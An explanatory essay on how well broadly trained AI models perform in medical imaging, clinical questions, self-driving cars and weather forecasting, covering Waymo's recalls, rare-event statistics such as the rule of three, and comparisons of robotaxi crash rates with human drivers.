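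On chest X-rays, the general-purpose models began with an average AUROC of 50.4 percent, about the same as chance, so their broad training alone was not enough for this task. After fine-tuning, they averaged 84.5 percent, close to the best medical model. The researchers left the models themselves unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the image features the models produced. Those features evidently contained a good deal of information about disease, even though the models had learned them from ordinary pictures on the web.

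The adaptation changed few parameters, but the X-ray collection has more than 223,000 training images. The result is therefore stronger evidence that hospitals don't need a specialized base model than that they don't need medical data. The comparison also favored the general-purpose models, because they had been adapted to the task and the medical models had not.

When both kinds of model were fine-tuned in the same way and tested on unfamiliar types of image, the general-purpose models still scored about 5 points higher in diagnosis, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 6 points higher in answering questions. Without fine-tuning, the medical models scored about 7 points higher in answering questions. A clinic with no data of its own may therefore do better with a medical model, but a clinic that can fine-tune has less reason to insist on one.

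An AUROC doesn't measure how many patients a hospital would misdiagnose. To use the model, the hospital has to choose a score above which it will call a doctor. A low threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and the right choice depends on how serious the disease is and how busy the doctors are. Zhong and colleagues did not measure errors at any such threshold or test how the model affected clinicians' decisions or patients' health. Their chest X-ray test set had 234 images, too few to show much about rare conditions.

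### Why medical training helps some language models and not others

Studies appear to conflict on whether medical training improves language models. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and found that most medical models beat the general-purpose models they came from. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 was worse than the original at choosing the definition of a medical term and at deciding whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon.

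Two other studies help explain the difference. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap...*, trained models of different sizes on German medical text. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had models write the conclusions of 81 medical reviews, both from memory and with summaries of the original studies provided. The table compares each base model with its medical version. Scores are comparable only within a row because the scales differ.

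| Study and task | Base model | Before medical training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues, questions with checkable answers (win rate) | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Same task | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same task | Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Keng and Sun, defining jargon (accuracy) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Keng and Sun, identifying jargon (accuracy) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 58.8% | 53.1% |
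| Doll and colleagues, German medical questions (accuracy) | Mistral, 7 billion | 49.7% | 56.3% |
| Same task | Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Ha and colleagues, conclusions from memory (0 to 5) | Gemma, 27 billion | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Ha and colleagues, conclusions with sources (0 to 5) | Gemma, 27 billion | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Medical training tends to help small models most. In the German study, the ordinary 24-billion-parameter model also beat every medically trained 7-billion-parameter model. In the reviews, medical training adds less when the model can look up facts. These results suggest that much of what medical training supplies is knowledge, which a larger model may already have and a smaller one can get from documents.

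The medical model and the original differed clearly only in identifying jargon; their difference in defining terms was small enough to be chance. In 367 of the 368 cases that the medical model got wrong and the original got right, the medical model had called an ordinary word jargon. Keng and Sun could close the gap by changing the weight given to certain internal components, which suggests that the model had kept its knowledge but become too likely to label words as jargon. It was also overconfident, which a doctor would find harder to notice than a gap in its knowledge.

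Large general-purpose models earned the highest scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on the checkable questions in the Medmarks suite, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led on the open-ended ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models on medical cases, also ranked GPT-5.2 first, at 39 percent, well ahead of any specialized model. These results favor the view that general models will eventually make domain training unnecessary, but the specialized models were mostly much smaller, and none of these studies tested whether a frontier model would improve further with the same medical training. Warner and colleagues expect it would.

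Neither general nor medical training protected models from false evidence in a test by Ha and colleagues. The researchers reversed the findings in the summaries they supplied, so that an effective treatment appeared ineffective. Every model drew a coherent but false conclusion from them, and scores fell to about 1 out of 5. The medical version of Gemma did no better than the others. A hospital that relies on documents to make up for a model's lack of medical training would need a way to catch bad documents that doesn't depend on the model.

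### From exam questions to patients

Medical exam questions usually contain the relevant facts and have an agreed answer, which multiple-choice questions list among the options. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in one small benchmark, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points, compared with 2 when they repeated the test with the options in the same order. The order has no medical meaning, and clinicians aren't given a list of possible diagnoses to choose from when they see a patient. Warner and colleagues caution that "benchmark performance is not equivalent to clinical competence".

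Comparisons with doctors are somewhat more informative. *LiveClin* (2026) gave physicians and models the same 100 clinical cases. Chief physicians were the most accurate. Only two models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, slightly outperformed the less senior attending physicians. Both models are now old, and newer ones might well do better. But a written case leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient.

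*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) is closer to practice because it used questions that clinicians had really asked. Practicing US physicians compared the answers without knowing which system had produced each one. They preferred OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and rated its answers as more accurate, more useful, more complete and easier to verify.

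An earlier comparison found that general-purpose tools did better than specialized ones, including OpenEvidence. Its questions came from a business version of ChatGPT, while those in the later study came from OpenEvidence, so each kind of tool did better on questions from its own users. This may be because people ask a tool the kinds of questions it answers well, or because its developers improve it on the questions they see. A hospital therefore can't assume that the tool that did best in one comparison would also do best on its own doctors' questions.

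The physicians' ratings also differed from those that general-purpose models gave the same answers, and the models were too confident in their grades. This weakens the evidence from benchmarks that use one model to grade another, as the Medmarks suite and the medical reviews do. However, Ha and colleagues found that their model judges agreed well with human raters on a sample.

Even a physician who prefers one answer to another is judging text, and none of these medical studies followed patients to see whether the models helped or harmed them. A trial of patient care would compare clinicians who have the tool with similar clinicians who don't, and record missed diagnoses, harmful treatments and delays. A more accurate model might do little good if doctors ignored it, and could do harm if they stopped checking for its rare mistakes.

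### What broad training and domain data contribute

The experiments suggest that broad training gives a model reusable visual features, medical knowledge and the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from a few attempts. Domain data teaches the model to use those abilities to produce the specific output a job requires, such as a distance in meters, a steering command or a score for a disease. Domain data matters most when the model has to be small, as it does in a car. Developers may need less of it as general-purpose models improve, but the jump in the X-ray results came from hundreds of thousands of labeled images, and the driving model improved ninefold after training on questions about traffic.

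Neither kind of success shows that a model is safe. These experiments rank models, and the best of them may still be unacceptable, as Gemma's driving score of 12.6 shows. They also tend to count errors equally or combine them in a formula suited to a leaderboard. For a hospital, missing a collapsed lung is more serious than missing an old rib fracture, but a model's average AUROC can improve while its detection of collapsed lungs gets worse.

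Even completing all 100 simulated scenarios without a mistake would show only that a model can handle those scenarios when its camera works and the simulator supplies the route.

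## Whether broad training covers rare situations

Researchers can test a model only on situations they have recorded or thought of, but a car on the road also meets situations that nobody anticipated. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a large fleet meets at least one every day. Engineers call this the long tail, and people hope foundation models will improve driving largely because they think broad training prepares a car for it.

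### How rare situations add up

Suppose a mattress falls off a truck in front of a car once in every million miles driven. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to see this about once in 83 years. Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, so it would encounter a falling mattress about twice a week. If 500 kinds of situation were each this rare, the fleet would encounter about 1,000 of them a week. Even if it handled 99 percent of them well, it would make about ten mistakes a week.

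Still rarer situations are harder to learn from. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds that each occur once in 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet would meet about 200 of them a week, but any one kind would come up only about once a year. In 200 million miles, roughly Waymo's total by August 2026, each kind would occur twice on average, but by chance about 14 percent of them (e⁻²), or 1,350 kinds, would never occur. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has counted the kinds of situation, but they show why a company can't expect to collect an example of everything.

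Regulators can use similar arithmetic to infer that a reported incident is probably not the only one. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, concluded from the fleet's mileage and its own discussions with Waymo that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high", NPR reported. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such incidents.

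### What a model might do with the unfamiliar

Wayve's Alex Kendall expects that a model with enough varied experience will be able to reason about things it has never seen. Waymo added a Gemini-trained vision-language model (VLM) to its system partly to handle such situations. Skeptics expect a neural network to be reliable only on inputs similar to its training examples. In their view, its errors become more frequent and harder to predict as the data it encounters in use differs more from its training data, a difference called distribution shift.

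These expectations are easier to test once "near" has a clear meaning. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, describe two ways a weather model might predict an event more extreme than any in its records for that place. It can work from milder events in the same place, which is extrapolation, or from equally extreme events of the same kind elsewhere, which is translocation.

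Broad training should help a car with translocation, such as dealing with a flooded road in San Antonio after training on floods in Houston, since a larger and more varied dataset is more likely to contain a suitable example. It is less clear whether broad training makes extrapolation possible, such as dealing with a flooded road after driving only through puddles.

### Why equal test scores can hide different behavior

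Ordinary tests often can't show how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave one reason in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They called a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on test data resembling the training data. These models can behave very differently in use, though developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

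Suppose two driving models learn to avoid closed lanes. One has learned to look for traffic cones, and the other for the orange signs that nearly always accompany them. Both get the same score in a test where every closure has cones and signs. But when a crew puts out cones without signs, the model that looks for signs drives into the closure. Both rules fit the training data about equally well, so chance may have determined which one each model learned.

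D'Amour and colleagues found the problem in image recognition, language processing and several medical uses. In one experiment, they trained models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers used at the start of training. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers recommended additional tests of the specific behavior that matters in use. Such tests help with known hazards, such as unfamiliar cameras, but engineers can't write tests for hazards nobody has thought of.

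Later work has found similar gaps in larger models, though these models differed in more than their random starting points. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3. By a standard measure of forecast error, GenCast was about 1 percent better across the whole globe and 3 to 5 percent better around tropical cyclones, but it underestimated the storms' strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did. In the Tongji University driving tests, two VLMs with nearly equal scores on traffic questions differed sixfold when they had to drive.

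### School buses

Waymo's recalls are the most detailed public record of how driverless cars built on foundation models fail in unusual situations. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, which publishes the report. The manufacturer writes the description of the defect, so the filings give Waymo's own account of what went wrong. Waymo owns its cars and can change their software remotely, so a "recall" doesn't mean that the cars go back to a workshop.

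The first of these filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes Waymo's December recall of 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. The cars had stopped or begun to stop, then moved off too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The new software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on to make room.

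The car had recognized the bus but failed to rank its priorities. It treated the bus as traffic to accommodate when it should have stayed still in case children were crossing. In one of the Austin cases, according to the school district, a student was still in the road.

The first known incident was on September 22. Waymo engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17 to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

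But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

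This time the error was in recognizing the signals, and a person made the decisive mistake. The November update could not have prevented it, because a car with the wrong information about the signals will drive on even if its priorities are correct.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The update may still have helped, since the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the fleet has grown since. NHTSA would need to compare the number of incidents per stopped bus encountered before and after the update to tell how much it helped.

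### A flooded road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes the defect as its cars' tendency on faster roads to behave this way, where they "may slow but not stop" for such water.

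The car detected the water, so recognition worked at least in part. But the phrase "potentially untraversable" in the filing doesn't establish what went wrong after that. The software may have underestimated the depth, which would be another failure of recognition. Or it may have estimated the depth well enough but given too much weight to keeping up with traffic, since a car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind.

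On the day of the incident, Waymo first responded by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not improve how the cars handled water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

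### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway trips. The company lists 13 incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

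The Phoenix incidents were failures of recognition. Waymo said that in the Bay Area, its software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway dangers, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. For example, a car that swerves away from a slow truck and through a line of cones may have detected the cones but given more weight to avoiding the truck.

Waymo limited freeway driving while it worked on new software. When it filed the recall on June 17, it promised only general improvements, but in July it gave NHTSA the details. The updated software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Freeway trips began to resume on June 25, and every driverless car had the update by June 29.

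The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

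California barred Waymo from state freeways starting November 11, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, but did not yet have a permanent fix.

A separate recall filed on the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Most human drivers would remember an instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it. Waymo completed an update for this problem on November 6, before filing the recall.

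### What the filings leave out

Waymo's filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones describe the automated driving system as a whole, without mentioning a VLM or a foundation model. Waymo had presented the VLM as part of that system in 2025, so the cars that drove into floodwater and construction zones in 2026 presumably had one on board. Warnings against driving into floodwater are common on the web, and any current chatbot can explain that drivers must stay stopped for a school bus. Cars that probably had access to this kind of knowledge still made mistakes that most people would find obvious.

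The filings do not show how the VLM contributed. It may have missed the cones in the Bay Area or recognized them too late to help. It may also have signaled the closure correctly, while the world decoder, which chooses the path, gave more weight to another hazard. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. Training on more images of construction zones might help if the VLM missed the cones, but it would do little if the decoder gave the VLM's signal too little weight.

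The best clue comes from the school-bus recall, which Waymo attributed to a change in how its cars predicted other road users' behavior, combined with an existing feature for making way. A more knowledgeable VLM might not have helped, since the car had already identified the bus and stopped for it. Broad training can teach a model that children may be crossing, but the rest of the system has to give that fact enough weight.

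The recalls are also an imperfect test of the long tail. A large fleet encounters school buses every weekday, and Waymo must have many recordings of traffic cones. Only some circumstances were unusual, such as a bus that the car seemed to be blocking. The failures therefore show that a system can respond badly to a particular combination of objects even when it has many examples of each one.

Recall filings also don't record successes, and the VLM may have steered cars away from many fires and floods. Waymo could measure the VLM's contribution by running the same rare scenes with and without it, and publish both sets of results.

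### Removing the strongest storms from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, where they controlled exactly what a model had seen. They used FourCastNet, which predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to make longer forecasts. They trained it on weather from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

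The researchers prepared five training sets. For one, they removed every moment when the air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly meant removing all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. Lower pressure indicates a stronger storm, and the Category 5 storms in this dataset fell below 970 hPa. Removing these moments cut the data by a quarter, so the researchers also made a control set of the same size that kept the strong storms and left out other weather at random. They trained 25 models, five on each set, from different random starting points.

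| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter missing, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| No Category 3 to 5 cyclones anywhere | Much too weak |
| None in the western Pacific | Some skill in the western Pacific |
| None in the North Atlantic | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The models trained without strong tropical cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker ones. The storms they predicted stopped strengthening at about 980 hPa, only slightly beyond the strongest in their training data. If a cyclone was already strong when a forecast began, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 mph in a day, they predicted a moderate storm, with no sign that anything was wrong. A forecaster relying on them might have seen no reason to order an evacuation.

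Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped considerably. Models trained on strong cyclones from everywhere except the western Pacific predicted that all the western Pacific test storms would intensify. For three of the 13 storms there, they did about as well as models trained on the complete data. This transfer between regions, called translocation, somewhat surprised the researchers because the model's inputs contain implicit information about location.

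The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by rising, moist air, while storms farther from the equator get it from temperature differences between air masses. Similarly, a self-driving car that learned about cones in parking lots might struggle with a freeway closure, where the cones look the same but the traffic around them behaves differently.

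The models trained on complete data, the control models and the models trained without strong cyclones all scored about the same on global weather, so one could not tell from the usual scores that some of them would fail on the most dangerous storms. The failure came from a known difference in training data, so it is not underspecification in the strict sense, but anyone who relies on the usual scores faces the same problem.

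### From one model to newer ones

The 2025 experiment used only FourCastNet, which takes relatively little compute to train repeatedly. In the 2026 study, Sun and colleagues examined how three other models forecast the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the area around the city. The most rain in the models' training data for that area was 33 millimeters. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 millimeters. The third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimeters.

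The training data contained storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. After further tests, the researchers attributed the successes to translocation, meaning that the models applied what they had learned from storms in other regions, and found no evidence of extrapolation. But retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms would have been very expensive, so the researchers relied on fine-tuning and an analysis of which regions influenced the forecasts, which provide less direct evidence than the cyclone experiment.

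AI forecasts of cyclones have since become much better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that a newer model, FGN, predicted cyclones' positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they compared, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a database of cyclones as well as on global weather. It predicts storms' strength better than specialized regional models. Training on more examples of cyclones evidently helped, so the weakness of earlier models was not a permanent limit on AI forecasting.

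These results apply most directly to a driving model trained mainly on driving. FourCastNet's training data included no text about hurricanes, whereas a VLM's web training data includes descriptions of nearly every road hazard. That may let the VLM handle situations for which it has no close example. But Waymo's recalls give some reason to doubt that training on descriptions of a hazard reliably teaches a model how a car should respond to it.

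### Learning from failures

Robotaxi companies can apply what they learn from one car's failure to the whole fleet, whereas other drivers learn nothing when one human driver gets a ticket for passing a school bus. Waymo had changed the software in every affected car within eight weeks of its first known school-bus incident. If each failure led to a permanent correction across the fleet, Waymo's cars would handle more rare situations every year.

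The freeway record shows how difficult such corrections can be. Waymo reported 13 incidents between April 11 and May 18, and 11 more in a similar period after the update, between October 1 and November 9. The filings don't give freeway miles for either period, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so the rate per mile may have fallen. The hazard was still serious enough for California to intervene.

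An update based on a handful of incidents also has to work in closures that look different from the ones engineers studied. A line of cones looks little like police cars moving slowly across a highway, though both mean the lanes ahead are closed. For a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles, the company may have a single example or none.

Restricting where the cars can go takes effect immediately, but the company must know where the hazard is likely to be. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods, and road agencies can share the locations of planned construction, but the company gets no advance notice of an improvised roadblock.

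### Rare situations and human drivers

Human drivers fail in unusual situations too. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, four of them while the Waymo was still waiting. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass stopped buses before deciding on the school-bus recall. A fleet can make conspicuous mistakes and still be safer overall. Waymo says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and it reported no collisions from either the school-bus defect or the closed-lane incidents in the fall.

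However, a fleet's mistakes are more likely to happen together than those of human drivers, who misread closures for many reasons, such as fatigue or a glance at a phone. Waymo's cars run the same software, so whatever confuses one may confuse others, as when seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. Even with a lower crash rate across the city, road crews could face more risk if robotaxis enter work zones more often than other cars do. Whether they do is unknown, because Waymo's filings don't compare its cars with human drivers at the same closures.

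## How much evidence a safety claim needs

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet of driverless cars can drive for years without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

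### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of a fatal failure in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. Its chance of completing one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and its chance of completing n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is very small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn).

Now suppose the fleet has driven n miles without a failure. Engineers can ask how high r could be before that clean record would have taken remarkable luck. By convention, they usually draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

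e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

If a fleet drives n miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n per mile, a formula statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the fleet would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a failure. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean record of that length can't establish that.

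To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At 50 percent confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles would be enough. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do.

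A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would almost certainly fail the 275-million-mile test. It would average three deaths over that distance, with only a 5 percent chance of none. Even a fleet twice as safe would fail more than three times out of four.

### Deaths and small improvements

A fleet that has a fatal crash can still pass, but it has to drive further. The table extends the calculation to fleets with a few deaths.

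| Deaths | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

A fleet with a true death rate 80 percent below the human rate would have about a three-in-four chance of passing a test that allows no more than one death in 435 million miles.

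Small improvements are much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by chance by about its square root, 6 or 7, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock found that the fleet would have only a 50 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement at that distance. For an 80 percent chance, it would need 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if it were only 5 percent safer than human drivers.

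The task is harder than it looks from these figures, which are calculated as if the human death rate were fixed and exactly known. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. If it took decades to show that a fleet was safe, the human rate used for comparison might be out of date by then.

### Benchmark scores and aircraft

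The same arithmetic limits what a benchmark can establish. If a model makes no errors in 10,000 test cases, the upper bound on its error rate is 3 in 10,000. If each case represents a decision that a car makes once a mile, the car could still make 30,000 errors in 100 million miles. Most errors don't kill anyone, but the score doesn't measure how many would. A perfect score on the 234 chest X-rays that Zhong and colleagues used would be consistent with an error rate as high as 1.3 percent.

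These bounds also assume that the test cases are independent. Ten thousand video frames from 100 drives are closer to 100 cases than to 10,000, since a model that recognizes a cyclist in one frame will probably recognize the same cyclist in the next.

Under the rule of three, supporting aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours with 95 percent confidence would require 3 billion failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's figure is lower, at roughly a billion hours, because it gives only an even chance of success.

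In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that neither testing nor any other method then available could justify claims of very low failure rates for software. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling number of failures as they fix bugs, but a fix may introduce a new fault. They can run several independently written programs side by side, but different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A careful development process makes faults less likely, but nobody knows how to infer such a low failure rate from it.

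Road safety is a less extreme case. At 30 miles per hour, one death in 92 million miles is one in about 3 million hours, about 300 times the rate aviation's target allows. A large fleet can therefore drive enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, but only after carrying passengers for years.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo is the only driverless operator to have published its mileage in enough detail for outsiders to calculate crash rates. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that in more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's Safety Impact data hub now covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026 and shows reductions of 95 and 82 percent.

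The hub's percentages correspond to about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, when human drivers would have had about 58. They also correspond to about 183 crashes with any injury, when human drivers would have had more than 1,000. The difference in serious crashes is too large to be luck, even with only three events. The upper bound for three events over that distance is 0.029 per million miles, and the human benchmark is 0.21, about seven times as high.

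The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169, and these made up almost half of all their injury crashes. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over the car behind.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

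The size of these reductions depends on the human benchmark, and Waymo has to make several choices to construct it. It starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where its cars operate. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most. Location affects the benchmark greatly, because human drivers have serious crashes about four times as often per mile in Waymo's San Francisco area as in Phoenix.

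Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

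Human drivers fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

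Some differences remain. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Its cars also drive empty between trips, so there are fewer people to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. Empty cars therefore can't account for most of the improvement.

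### Peer-reviewed and independent analyses

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Anyone can check the results because Waymo publishes its mileage and links each crash to a report in NHTSA's public database.

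The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study of driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They decided that 22 percent of the incidents would, or might, have led to a police report.

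Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of crashes with injuries or deaths was 81 percent lower. The second figure is close to Waymo's own, though the two use very different benchmarks for human drivers. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.7. Their benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo's gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. The IIHS method also leaves out minor incidents involving Waymo's cars, which lowers Waymo's rate too.

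This agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's safety advantage comes from its choice of benchmark, although the exact percentage in any one city depends on it. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, says in Waymo's June report that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

According to Quartz (2026), analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The human average used for comparison also includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is the right benchmark for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent today, but a lenient one for judging how well a machine should drive.

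A crash rate also leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. When a Waymo passes a stopped school bus and no child is in the way, its crash record doesn't change. Such mistakes are more common than the injuries they could cause, so counting them gives earlier warning of a problem.

### Fatal crashes, compared like with like

Waymo's record is strong on injuries but much less conclusive on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through 2024. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

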